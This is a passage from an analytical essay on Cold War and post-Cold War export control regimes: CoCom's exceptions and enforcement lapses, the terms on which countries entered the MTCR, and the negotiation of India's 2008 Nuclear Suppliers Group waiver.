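| South Korea | Memorandum, 1987, ratified 1989 | 5 of 3,182 | 0 of 4,017 | 11 |
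| Taiwan | None | 5 of 4,860 | 12 of 4,972 | 17 |

Under the joining condition, an agreement had to cut refusals by enough to cover lost sales and the cost of running controls. In 1989 the United States refused 0.24 percent of applications for Taiwan, which had no agreement, and 0.23 percent of those for Singapore, which had one. Applied to the $2.7 billion of exports that Washington approved for Singapore that year, the difference of 0.01 percentage points is worth about $270,000, which would barely pay for a licensing office. By value, Washington refused a smaller share of Taiwan's orders (0.11 percent) than of Singapore's (0.37 percent).

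The difference in waiting time was larger. Applications for Taiwan took 17 business days on average, against 10 for Singapore. If a delay costs the buyer as much as borrowing the purchase price at 10 percent a year, the shorter wait for Singapore was worth about $7 million a year. But the agreement may not have caused the difference, since applications for South Korea, which had not yet received any benefits, took only 11 days.

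Singapore's own record is the strongest evidence for the agreement. Refusals fell from 26 in 1987 to 12 in 1988 and 3 in 1989, though the value of the refused goods fell less, from $15.2 million to $10.2 million. Even if the agreement caused the whole improvement, it saved Singapore about $5 million in orders a year, before subtracting the cost of its new controls and any sales it gave up.

The table does not show the benefit of no longer needing a license for some exports. Those exports drop out of the figures, and the remaining applications are for more sensitive goods, which officials are more likely to refuse. Between 1987 and 1989, applications fell by about a third for Switzerland and Finland and by 40 percent for Austria, while they rose slightly for Taiwan and by a quarter for South Korea. Other changes in the rules and in trade could explain some of this, but the pattern suggests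 that the European neutrals gained more than their refusal rates imply. This weakens the panel's evidence on rewards but not its judgment of the threat, because Taiwan was not being punished.

The same kind of threat had worked on Switzerland in 1951, when Washington held back licenses for goods the Swiss badly needed. By 1989 the United States was approving $12.1 billion of exports to Taiwan a year, and American firms would have lost much of that business if the government had carried out its threat. Taiwanese buyers could have turned to other suppliers, because most other CoCom governments rarely restricted sales to non-target countries. The National Academies reported that Britain thought some programme for third countries was better than none.

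### Easier terms for the targets

CoCom also relaxed its treatment of some of the countries it had been created to restrict. In 1985 members accepted an American proposal to let more advanced goods go to China without the group's review, up to a new technical threshold that became known as the "China Green Line". Western governments saw less danger in selling to China after it changed its foreign and economic policies following the Cultural Revolution.

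Many Europeans told visitors from the National Academies in 1986 that Washington had deliberately not consulted them about the change so that American companies could reach the Chinese market first. The visitors asked for evidence and heard only vague anecdotes, but the suspicion harmed CoCom, which had no treaty and relied on trust. The Green Line also gave Washington something to offer the neutrals. It let Austria, Finland and Switzerland re-export American goods below the threshold to China without asking first.

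In June 1990 CoCom agreed to special treatment in limited areas for Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. It promised broader relief later to countries that posed less of a threat and had adopted safeguards to protect the technology they imported. The neutrals had made a similar bargain in the 1950s, getting Western goods in return for keeping them from going further east.

CoCom took a larger step in 1992, when it set up a cooperation forum with its former targets. An online encyclopedia entry, *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*, describes this as an agreement to expand membership to the former Soviet Union, but CoCom closed two years later without admitting Russia. The forum let former targets discuss controls but not decide them, much as Third Country Cooperation had done for Singapore.

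### Exceptions and discipline

CoCom members could make exceptions to their own rules. A company that wanted to sell a listed item to a Soviet bloc buyer for civilian use applied to its own government. If the government favoured the sale, it asked the other members for an exception, which needed unanimous consent. Because every member could see and object to its competitors' sales, many suspected others of objecting for commercial gain. Smaller governments added to the suspicion by asking their own industries for technical advice on foreign companies' applications.

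CoCom members requested thousands of exceptions a year during the East-West détente of the 1970s, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025), which argues that controls on China will weaken in similar ways. In one case, the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviets improve their missile guidance. As Washington asked for more exceptions, other governments did too, and some ignored CoCom altogether. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded members to stop granting the Soviet Union exceptions for items under the general embargo.

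The exceptions continued to cause damage after they ended. In 1987 American intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers, which made them harder for NATO to track. Investigators traced the improvement to computer-controlled milling machines that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned company, had sold to the Soviets in breach of CoCom's rules. Toshiba had turned the Soviets down before, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment. French officials defended the French sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits, that détente had been "in vogue" and that CoCom "did not work very well".

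Toshiba stopped refusing orders when it saw that its rivals were accepting them, which is a clear example of controls losing credibility. All the governments involved belonged to CoCom. Membership had been a poor guide to how countries behaved since the 1950s, when Sweden, a non-member, turned away Polish orders that NATO countries filled.

The scandal led CoCom members to tighten enforcement. In October 1987 Japan and the United States pledged a "major revitalization" of CoCom, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). By early 1988 France, Norway and Japan had strengthened their penalties or enforcement, and French authorities had charged four people under anti-espionage laws over another illegal export, according to *U.S. Seeks Support for Strengthening Of Export Controls at Cocom Meeting*. Members also set up a working group to agree on common licensing and enforcement standards,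 which they promised to meet in full by April 1991.

It is harder to judge how much the lapses helped the Soviet military. The Pentagon estimated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. But in 1982 a senior CIA official said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about three-quarters of the militarily significant Western technology. If that was right, all other routes, including exceptions and illegal sales, accounted for about a quarter. Even so, a single purchase could matter a great deal, as it did with the propellers.

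Growth in membership did less harm to CoCom than exceptions did. Spain joined in the mid-1980s and Australia later in the decade, so neither can explain the lapses of the 1970s. Japan and Norway had belonged since the early 1950s. The larger group did include more governments with small enforcement budgets, and a National Academies delegation that visited Europe in 1986 got the impression, largely from American embassy officials, that enforcement was uneven. Some West Germans thought that CoCom already had two tiers in practice. The planned single European market threatened to make uneven enforcement a bigger problem, because goods could move freely to the member with the weakest controls and be exported from there.

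The unanimity rule made uneven enforcement worse. One member's objection could keep an item on the list after most members had stopped believing in the control, and the National Academies warned in 1987 that governments would then support the control in name but enforce it loosely. They proposed letting members remove items without unanimity. CoCom kept the unanimity rule but shortened the list, removing thirty entries in June 1990 and agreeing to replace the rest with a smaller "core list". In 1991 the National Academies recommended limiting that list to goods that came only from CoCom members or fully cooperating outsiders. They also proposed letting those outsiders observe and contribute to decisions about the list, possibly as full members.

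## Admission on conditions: the missile, arms and chemical groups

CoCom's six cooperating countries all became full members of the missile group, the MTCR, as the Cold War ended. Austria, Finland, New Zealand and Sweden joined in 1991, and Ireland and Switzerland in 1992. None of them had a missile programme that worried the existing members, so there was little to bargain over.

The missile group found it harder to admit countries whose programmes it had been trying to stop. The Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* names Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa among the countries whose missile work led the seven founders to act. Argentina joined in 1993 and Brazil and South Africa in 1995, and all three ended missile projects to get in. India joined in 2016 without doing so. Israel and Pakistan are still outside.

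### The two categories

The MTCR divides goods into two categories. Category I covers large rockets and drones, those that can carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km, which members rarely export. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) quotes an American negotiator, Richard Speier, who explained that a fairly simple nuclear weapon weighs about 500 kg and that 300 km is the strategic distance in the smallest regions where the negotiators thought someone might use one.

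Category II covers less sensitive goods, many of them with civilian uses, such as propellants, structural materials and navigation instruments. Governments judge these exports case by case. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological missile warheads, which can weigh much less than nuclear ones. Members then added to the category complete missiles that can fly at least 300 km, whatever weight they carry.

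Large satellite launch rockets fall into Category I because their technology is almost identical to that of a ballistic missile. Washington needed about eighteen months to persuade the other founders to control them (Bowen 1997, *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*). A country that only wanted to launch its own satellites would therefore meet the same refusals as one building missiles.

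These rules restrict what members export and do not limit the missiles they build for themselves. The considerations for admission listed on the MTCR's membership page likewise concern an applicant's commitment to non-proliferation and how well it controls its exports. The demand that applicants give up missiles came from the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021), American policy requires new members to eliminate or forgo Category I ballistic missiles unless they are recognized nuclear-weapon states. Because any member can veto an applicant, the United States could impose this condition alone and decide when to drop it.

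### What the American sanctions law is worth

Under a 1990 American law, MTCR membership protects a country's exporters, and the foreign companies that supply it, from penalties. The U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons* requires the president to punish a foreign company that knowingly sells MTCR goods for missile work in a country that is not an "MTCR adherent". For Category II goods, the company loses missile-related American government contracts and export licenses for two years. For Category I goods, it loses all American government contracts and all licenses for American arms for at least two years. If the sale contributed substantially to another country's missiles, the United States must also stop importing the company's products. The president can waive the penalties on national security grounds.

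The law exempts from sanctions any sale that an adherent's government has authorized and any sale to a buyer in an adherent country. A company in a member state therefore needs to satisfy only its own licensing office, and a member's space agency can buy abroad without exposing its suppliers to sanctions. The U.S. Code's *Authority relating to MTCR adherents* defines adherents as all members and any outsiders that apply the MTCR's rules under an understanding with the United States.

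In the early 1990s, India's space agency arranged to buy cryogenic engines, which burn supercooled fuel, from the Russian company Glavkosmos. The United States imposed sanctions on both the agency and the company, although the engines were for a civilian satellite launcher, according to Sood (2018) in *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes*. Neither India nor Russia was then a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime. If India had been, the exemption for buyers in adherent countries would have covered the sale.

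In 1999 Congress narrowed the exemption from US sanctions for countries that pledge to follow the regime's rules without joining. An understanding reached after 1 January 2000 qualifies only if the country specifically agrees not to make the exports that the sanctions target, or accepts that Washington may still punish them. Full members keep the exemption without giving either assurance.

### Projects ended before entry

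The terms of entry varied a great deal among countries that had missiles or were developing them.

| Country | Joined | Terms | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1993 | Ended the Condor II missile | Before entry |
| South Africa | 1995 | Ended a ballistic missile and the space launcher linked to it | Before entry |
| Brazil | 1995 | Ended three missile projects, kept its space launcher | Before entry |
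| Russia | 1995 | Kept its arsenal as a nuclear-weapon state | Partial, with doubtful exports after entry |
| Ukraine | 1998 | Kept its Scud missiles | Gave up nuclear weapons before entry |
| South Korea | 2001 | Accepted a range limit of 300 km | Limit loosened at entry and again in 2012 |
| India | 2016 | Kept its nuclear-armed missiles | Exports before entry, its own missiles not at all |

Argentina's Condor II missile was to have a range of 800 to 1,000 km. The government described it as a satellite launcher, but in July 1988 American intelligence revealed a plan to supply Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each. Western European companies provided many of the parts and much of the expertise. Some were in MTCR countries and others were in Sweden and Switzerland, which had not yet joined. Argentina and its partners ended the project in 1990. Spector counts this as a success for the MTCR,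 but adds that outside events, such as changes of government and easing rivalries, helped in nearly every such case.

South Africa gave up the most. In 1994 it abandoned a ballistic missile and the closely linked space launcher, and it joined the missile group the following year. Brazil also joined that year but kept its launcher.

*Brazil's Accession to the MTCR* (Bowen, 1996) traces the bargain that brought Brazil into the regime. Brazil had built small research rockets, the Sonda series, since the 1960s and was developing them into a satellite launcher, the VLS. In the 1980s two Brazilian firms used the same technology to develop ballistic missiles, and the armed forces oversaw both the missile and space programmes. Brazilian engineers reportedly helped Iraq extend the range of its Scuds. The United States persuaded the MTCR's members to stop selling Brazil space technology, and talked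 the French government out of approving a transfer of rocket motors. By the early 1990s work on the launcher had almost stopped, partly because Brazil could not get a guidance system.

Brazil then changed its policies in stages. In February 1994 it set up a civilian space agency and promised to follow the MTCR's guidelines. In August 1995 President Fernando Henrique Cardoso declared that Brazil had no long-range missiles for weapons of mass destruction and did not intend to make, import or export any. On 5 October the Senate passed an export control law with penalties that included imprisonment. Six days later the MTCR's members admitted Brazil, on condition that it had ended three missile projects.

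The embargo was only one cause of the change. Bowen also points to the return of civilian rule, better relations with Argentina and Brazil's hope of a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Brazilian officials wanted guidance technology from European firms, and foreign customers for their launch site at Alcântara, near the equator, where rockets need less fuel. They also expected easier talks with Washington after joining, according to a Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1996) cable. Joining met one American demand, but within months the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, used a visit to urge Brazil to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the same cable reports.

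In May 1995 the Clinton administration determined that Russia had transferred advanced missile technology to Brazil. US law called for sanctions, but the administration waived them to encourage Brazil to join the missile group. Skeptics also criticized a side agreement to an American-Russian arms treaty. It let Russia and Ukraine launch satellites from foreign sites on converted intercontinental missiles, and the skeptics feared that the technology could leak from a site such as Alcântara in Brazil. Bowen replied that Brazil posed less of a risk by then because it had ratified a nuclear-free zone for Latin America and signed a regional ban on chemical and biological weapons.

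That reply does not explain why South Africa had to give up its launcher when Brazil did not. Brazil's missiles and its launcher both came from the Sonda rockets, so there was little technical reason to treat the two countries differently. Brazil may have been allowed to keep its launcher because it had transferred its space programme to civilians, or because the unfinished VLS still depended on parts that members could refuse to sell.

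### Missiles kept at entry

The Soviet Union sold more complete missiles to developing countries in the 1970s and 1980s than anyone else, but the founders of the missile group left it out of their negotiations. Russia joined in 1995 as a nuclear-weapon state, so nobody asked it to disarm, and all it could offer was restraint in its exports. It had already promised in the early 1990s to follow the group's guidelines. But two years after it joined, Bowen wrote that numerous recent cases of proliferation from Russia had called into question its ability or intention to enforce the rules. In 2000 Congress required the president to certify each year that Russian partners in American rocket ventures had not been reported for certain transfers to Iran. American contracts with Russian companies evidently gave Washington more leverage than Russia's membership did.

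Ukraine inherited Scud missiles from the Soviet Union and refused to give them up. Its talks with Washington were at an impasse in 1997, but in 1998 the United States made an exception and let it join the missile group and keep the missiles. Poland and the Czech Republic, which joined the same year, had destroyed theirs partly to improve their chances of admission. Slovakia also eliminated its Category I missiles but is still not a member.

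South Korea agreed with the United States in 1979 not to build missiles with a range of more than 180 km. To bring South Korea into the MTCR, Washington raised the limit to 300 km in 2001. In 2012 Washington agreed to 800 km with a 500 kg payload, which is well inside Category I. By 2015 South Korea had tested a missile that flew 500 km and planned to deploy 800 km missiles in 2017.

The charge that terms softened for countries Washington favoured is therefore fair as a description of American policy. The best reply is Spector's argument that a missile is much less dangerous in a country that has convincingly renounced weapons of mass destruction, as long as that country does not export it to one that has not. Ukraine had given up its Soviet nuclear weapons, and South Korea faced North Korean missiles. The concessions also broke none of the MTCR's rules, which do not cover what members build.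 But they made it harder to tell the next applicant that it had to disarm, and they did not help Slovakia, which had met the terms.

### Promises from outside

By SIPRI's count, thirteen countries exported newly built missiles with a range of more than 280 km between 1987 and 2021, and eight of them are MTCR members. Members have dealt with some of the other five by accepting a promise to follow the regime's guidelines.

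Israel made its promise to the United States, and this exempts it from the American sanctions law. The promise covers Israel's exports but not its own missiles, and most observers believe that some of these carry nuclear warheads. If Israel applied for membership, American policy would require it to give up those missiles, since the NPT does not recognize it as a nuclear-weapon state. Israel already has the main legal benefit of membership, so it has little reason to apply. The promise did not change Israel's missile programme, and Spector counts the programme's growth among the MTCR's setbacks.

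China's sale to Saudi Arabia of missiles with a range of 2,700 km came to light in March 1988 and alarmed Washington. China later pledged, in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, to halt missile exports. According to Sood, the United States had imposed sanctions on Chinese and Pakistani companies over missiles for Pakistan, and lifted them when China agreed not to export missiles above the MTCR's thresholds. The United States therefore lifted the sanctions before it could see whether China would keep its promise.

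The pledge of November 2000 was more detailed. China said it would not help other countries build ballistic missiles able to carry nuclear weapons and would publish a list of goods needing a license. The list appeared in August 2002 and closely matched the MTCR's. The United States still imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies in 2003 and 2004 over exports to Iran.

China applied to join the missile group in 2004 and promised to follow its guidelines in the meantime. Several members opposed the application, including the United States, which cited China's weak controls on missile exports. The Arms Control Association describes the application as rejected, while Spector describes it as still under review in 2018. The difference matters little in practice, because admission requires consensus and a single objection is enough to keep China out.

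China's conduct changed only partly before it applied. It no longer sells complete missile systems, but Chinese firms kept supplying technology to missile programmes abroad, and in 2017 Washington was still imposing sanctions on firms that helped North Korea. American officials told Spector that Beijing was committed to its controls but could not enforce them across such a large volume of trade. Whether a country is unwilling or unable to enforce its controls matters little to its application, because the members look for controls that work.

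China could fairly object that the MTCR's members had admitted Russia in 1995, only months after Washington found that Russia had transferred missile technology to Brazil. In 2008 Russia itself argued for letting China in, saying the regime should be open to countries with significant missile technology. But by 2004 the members had seen questionable Russian exports continue after Russia joined. Admitting China would also have put sales approved by Beijing beyond the reach of US sanctions, because the sanctions law exempts any sale that a member's government has authorized.

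Since 2014 a country outside the MTCR has also been able to become a formal adherent without anyone's approval. It writes to the French foreign ministry, which handles the MTCR's correspondence, and promises to control everything on the MTCR's list, including later additions. In return it gets briefings on changes to the list, may propose changes and can meet the chair. As the American law is worded, the letter alone does not bring the exemption from sanctions, which requires an understanding with Washington.

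Only Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia have become formal adherents to the MTCR guidelines. All four have faced obstacles to full membership. Estonia and Latvia belong to the EU and NATO, and Russia has refused to approve any applicant from either since 2004. Türkiye has blocked Cyprus for years, and several members have opposed Kazakhstan. SIPRI reports that some governments see adherence as "second class membership" and fear that it would become permanent. The MTCR made at least 26 outreach visits to non-members between 2012 and 2022, but of the countries visited only Kazakhstan has become an adherent. Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates already apply the guidelines without formal status, and SIPRI suggests that members might agree on them more easily than on the current applicants.

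### India's three admissions

India tightened its export controls on chemicals first. In the 1980s, Indian manufacturers sold dual-use chemicals that ended up in Iran and Iraq, whose war involved chemical weapons. According to Sood, this helped change official attitudes toward the supplier groups, which India had regarded as a way to keep technology from developing countries. India published a control list for chemicals in 1993 and lists for nuclear and other sensitive goods in 1995. In 2000 it combined them into a single list with eight categories, known as SCOMET, which made it easier to match the groups' lists. A 2005 law added controls on know-how, brokering, transshipment and unlisted goods.

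In July 2005 India promised the United States that it would bring its export controls into line with those of the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The promise was part of the bargain that led to India's 2008 nuclear waiver, and Congress made nuclear cooperation depend on the president finding that India had kept it. India also pledged in 2008 to follow the MTCR's guidelines. It therefore controlled its exports well before it joined any group, mainly in return for nuclear trade. When India applied to the MTCR in June 2015, its missiles were the main thing left to bargain over, and the members let India keep them.

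Italy blocked India's application to the Missile Technology Control Regime in October 2015, when the two governments were in dispute over two Italian marines accused of killing Indian fishermen. SIPRI cites a report on the failed bid as evidence that quarrels unrelated to missiles affect admissions. India joined in June 2016 without having changed anything about its missiles.

India's absence from the NPT did not keep it out of the MTCR. The Heritage Foundation's *Enhancing India's Role in the Global Nonproliferation Regime* (2010) had called that absence "a major stumbling block" and described NPT membership as an important requirement for joining, but the group's history suggests otherwise. No treaty governs missiles, and the MTCR's considerations for admission do not mention one. France helped found the group in 1987, five years before it joined the NPT. Brazil had been a member for twenty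 months when, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil to Consider Joining the NPT*, Cardoso sent the treaty to the Brazilian congress for ratification in June 1997.

The arms group, Wassenaar, admitted India in 2017. Its criteria include the NPT, but only "where applicable", so members could overlook it. The Heritage Foundation had expected India to join this group more easily because it deals mainly with conventional weapons and India had exported major arms to only eight countries since 2004. The Australia Group admitted India in 2018. India already belonged to the chemical and biological weapons treaties that the group requires participants to join. In 2009 Rory Medcalf and Amandeep Gill had predicted that India would find the Australia Group easier to join than the MTCR, but it was the last of the three groups to admit India.

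India gained less technology from joining the MTCR than its long campaign might suggest. Sood argues that the benefit of membership is that it reassures other governments, which makes them readier to approve licenses. In 2018 the United States was still not supplying India with Category I goods. However, foreign companies that sell missile technology to India now fall under the exemption in the American sanctions law.

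The objection to India's entry is that it was treated as a recognized nuclear-weapon state without being one. It had tested a missile with a range of 3,500 to 5,000 km, and American policy allowed new members to keep such missiles only if they were among the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT. Spector considers the admission consistent with the terms that applied to France, Russia, Britain and the United States, but this assumes that India should be treated like those countries, which is the point in dispute. The Heritage Foundation had argued instead that members had to decide whether the groups existed to press countries to join the NPT or to limit the spread of dangerous technology, and that India would be more useful for the second purpose as a member.

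That argument is sound on exports, since India had followed the guidelines for eight years before it joined. It does not explain why India is the only country to have joined the MTCR since 2015, when nine others also applied.

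## The waiver: India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2008

India could join the missile, arms and chemical groups without giving up its nuclear weapons because no fixed rule in those groups prevented it. But the NSG required full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear facilities, and India would not open its weapons plants to inspectors. In September 2008 the group's 45 members waived the requirement for India alone.

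### From India's test to the full-scope rule

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The United States had provided heavy water for India's programme. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to declassified records in the Wilson Center's *The Making of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1974-1976*.

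Kissinger's advisers wanted the main exporters to agree on common rules, and France was the hardest to recruit. It was a major nuclear supplier and, like India later, a holdout from the NPT. French officials rejected full-scope safeguards and feared that other countries would accuse them of joining a "cartel". But West Germany and Japan were unlikely to take part without France. Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, and the founders left full-scope safeguards out of the guidelines. The veto that Ireland and New Zealand held over India's waiver in 2008 therefore came from a concession made to recruit France in 1975.

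Under the 1977 guidelines, a buyer had to accept inspection only of what it imported and what it made with those imports. Several governments went further on their own. Canada required full-scope safeguards from 1976, Australia and Sweden from 1977 and the United States from 1978, but Japan waited until 1989 and Germany until 1990. In *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Strulak (1993) blamed the long deadlock on commercial interest. He was the Polish diplomat who chaired the 1992 meeting that ended it.

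That meeting followed the 1991 Gulf War, which had revealed how much Iraq's secret weapons programme relied on goods from NSG members. On 3 April 1992, in Warsaw, the 27 members made full-scope safeguards a condition of supplying Trigger List items (IAEA, *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards*, 1992). They exempted existing contracts and goods essential to the safety of existing plants. VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a brief from a Vienna research centre, confirms that the rule still applies to every non-nuclear-weapon state except India.

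The 1992 rule closed most nuclear trade to India, Israel and Pakistan. Enforcement was imperfect, since Russia sold India fuel for its two Tarapur reactors in 2001 and 2006. But India was short of uranium, and by the time of the waiver the shortage had sharply cut the electricity its reactors produced.

### The bargain of July 2005

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Manmohan Singh, India's prime minister, announced that they would seek to end this isolation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* records that Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to work with allies to change international rules, so as to allow "full civil nuclear energy cooperation and trade with India".

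In return, India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors, and sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. India would also continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and support a treaty ending the production of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs. It would not pass enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it, and it would follow the NSG's export rules.

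The United States made its offer for strategic reasons that had little to do with nuclear trade. Perkovich's *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal* describes officials who saw China as the only country that might rival the United States and wanted India as a counterweight. They persuaded Bush to tell negotiators not to constrain India's strategic capabilities, which practically ruled out asking India to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty or to stop making fissile material for bombs. John Bolton and Robert Joseph, two officials who specialized in non-proliferation, privately disagreed with lifting the rules. The administration did not consult even France and Russia, which both favoured trade with India, because it expected wider talks to slow and dilute the plan.

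Robert Einhorn of CSIS argued in October 2005 that most of India's pledges were "simply reaffirmation of existing positions", as Saira Bano notes in a study of the waiver talks. India was already observing a test moratorium and had supported negotiations on a fissile material treaty for years. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution also obliged it to control sensitive exports.

### Fourteen reactors out of twenty-two

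India's largest new concession was to open more reactors to inspection. In March 2006 Singh promised to place 14 of India's 22 thermal power reactors, the ordinary kind, under IAEA safeguards by 2014. Six of the 14 were already under safeguards through earlier agreements, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink*, so the deal added eight. The other eight thermal reactors remained outside safeguards, as did two fast breeder reactors, which can produce more bomb-usable material than they consume. India would also decide whether each future reactor was civilian or military.

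The US Congress added conditions in December 2006. The Hyde Act let the president waive parts of American law for India only after determining that seven things had happened. *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* (Squassoni 2008) lists all seven, including a credible separation plan, a declaration of civilian plants filed with the IAEA, "substantial progress" on an Additional Protocol and a consensus decision by the NSG to permit the trade.

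American law also requires nuclear exports to stop if a non-nuclear-weapon state tests a nuclear device. A president can waive the cut-off, but the waiver takes at least 60 days to take effect and Congress can vote against it. Unless the NSG adopted similar terms, an Indian test would stop American sales while French and Russian firms could go on selling. Washington therefore had a commercial reason to ask the group for terms as strict as its own law, but it asked for far looser ones because India insisted on a "clean" waiver. Howard Berman, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, warned in August 2008 that the looser terms would hurt American firms and put the deal at risk in Congress.

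India also needed an inspection agreement with the IAEA. Officials finished a draft in March 2008, but the communist parties whose votes kept Singh in power objected to closer ties with Washington. Singh went ahead, lost their support and survived a confidence vote on 22 July by 275 to 256. The IAEA's board approved the agreement by consensus on 1 August.

The IAEA usually makes a separate agreement for each plant in a country outside the NPT. India's was the first "umbrella" agreement, which let it add reactors over time. In mid-July Pakistan complained that the board would be approving an agreement without knowing which plants it covered. Ten days later India circulated an informal list, which did not oblige it to place the listed plants under inspection.

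The two sides also disagreed about whether inspections were permanent. In the preamble, India reserved a right to take undefined "corrective actions" if foreign fuel supplies stopped. Anil Kakodkar, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, and other officials suggested that permanent safeguards depended on permanent supplies. A source at the IAEA replied that a preamble creates no rights or obligations, and that a plant could leave inspection only if India and the agency agreed that its material was gone or no longer usable. The operative text supports the agency's reading, but the two sides never announced a shared interpretation.

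### The American draft and the August meeting

On 6 August the United States sent its proposal to Germany, which chaired the NSG that year. Kimball (2008), in *U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines*, published it a week later for the Arms Control Association. The draft described India as a "contributing partner in the non-proliferation regime" and had members welcome its efforts. It would have let them sell nuclear goods to India's inspected civilian plants, requiring only that they "maintain contact and consult" with one another.

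An earlier American draft, from March 2006, would have let a government sell to India only if it was satisfied that India was fully meeting its commitments. American officials dropped that condition after India objected. They also added a sentence about India's "participation" in decisions on changing the guidelines, which Kimball thought would in effect give a non-member a veto.

The members met in Vienna on 21 and 22 August. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland made a joint statement, and the journalist Siddharth Varadarajan obtained their opening remarks and published them in *NSG statement by the 'Gang of Six'* (2008). The six countries accepted that India had a "unique need" for secure energy and promised that their amendments would not obstruct civilian cooperation. They also said that all the substantive amendments drew on ideas already in UN resolutions,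 members' own laws or existing supply agreements.

Governments proposed more than 50 amendments on the first day. The most contested would have ended trade if India tested another weapon. Others would have barred sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, or required an Additional Protocol or regular reviews of India's conduct. Canada and Japan also reportedly supported some changes. The meeting ended without a decision. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, David Mulford, the US ambassador in New Delhi, told envoys from the six countries that Washington was shocked and India felt betrayed.

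The second draft, dated 31 August, added that members would tell one another about their cooperation with India and could call a special consultation if circumstances required one. In *Revised U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), Kimball called the changes cosmetic because the guidelines already allowed special meetings, and said the group was unlikely to agree that week.

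### Three days in Vienna

The members met again on 4 September, two days after Berman released the State Department's answers to his committee's questions. The administration had written that American fuel assurances were not "meant to insulate India against the consequences of a nuclear explosive test". According to *Thirty words that saved the day* (Varadarajan, 2008), New Zealand and Ireland, among others, asked why the NSG should settle for less than Washington's own policy.

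A diplomat from one of the six countries told Varadarajan that an automatic cut-off after a test had been "our absolute bottom line from the beginning". The six were willing to leave the word "test" out of the text, but they wanted the waiver to lapse if India abandoned the commitments it rested on. *Last-ditch talks on to avert NSG dead-end* (2008) quotes the same diplomat as saying that Russia and France opposed an automatic cut-off more strongly than India did. Both were large suppliers, and neither wanted a committee to decide when its contracts ended.

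The way forward came from Germany, whose officials had urged India for at least a month to restate its non-proliferation policy in public. Pranab Mukherjee, India's external affairs minister, first tried this in a private letter to the German foreign minister, and on 5 September he sent a formal statement to the whole group. The *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (2008) repeated India's commitment to "a voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing". India had said all this before, and it asked members not to append the statement to the waiver.

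The statement changed the mood but did not satisfy the six. "Voluntary declarations do not have the same value as agreed NSG text," one of their diplomats said. Norway, the Netherlands and others then proposed mentioning the statement in the waiver. Members agreed that their policy would be "based on" India's commitments, "as reiterated by India on September 5, 2008".

Argentina and Brazil secured a further phrase, "without prejudice to national positions thereon", to protect their own access to enrichment and reprocessing technology. Indian officials welcomed it because they thought it would make it easier for a friendly supplier to resist a call to end trade.

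The argument over exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology ended in a similar compromise. Members were already negotiating general criteria for such exports, and one proposal would have limited them to NPT parties. American diplomats cited the possibility of that rule to persuade other members not to insist on a ban for India. Governments also gave assurances that they did not intend to sell India the technology. The waiver only repeats the group's existing advice to show restraint.

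| Issue | First American draft | What critics sought | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new Indian test | Members stay in contact | Automatic end to trade | Members must meet if one of them asks |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | No specific mention | A ban on sales to India | Existing advice on restraint repeated |
| Checking on India | No reporting | Regular reviews of its conduct | Members report certain sales to one another |
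| India's pledges | Members note and welcome them | Waiver lapses if India breaks them | Policy "based on" them |
| Changes to the guidelines | India's "participation" in decisions | No special role for India | Consultation with the group's chair |

At 2 a.m. on 6 September, New Zealand, Ireland, Austria and China had still not agreed. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, lobbied governments by phone, and Bush called the Chinese president, Hu Jintao. Lewis (2008), in *India Gets NSG Waiver*, thought China had been working behind the scenes to block the waiver and that Bush's call overcame its resistance. Varadarajan thought the call had more to do with "placating their egos". By eleven o'clock all four had agreed, and the group adopted the waiver by consensus. One diplomat told Reuters the decision met with "complete silence", according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress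 Approve Nuclear Trade with India*.

Any one of the four could have stopped the waiver, and Perkovich's interviews help explain why none did. Diplomats and members of parliament from smaller countries said their leaders and businesses feared economic and political penalties from the United States, France, Russia and India. These countries would readily have stood with Germany if it had held out. But Germany wanted to protect its firms' chances at Indian government contracts, and Sweden hoped to sell India conventional arms. The consensus rule gave each government a veto, but any government that used it would have faced the consequences almost alone.

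### The vote in Congress

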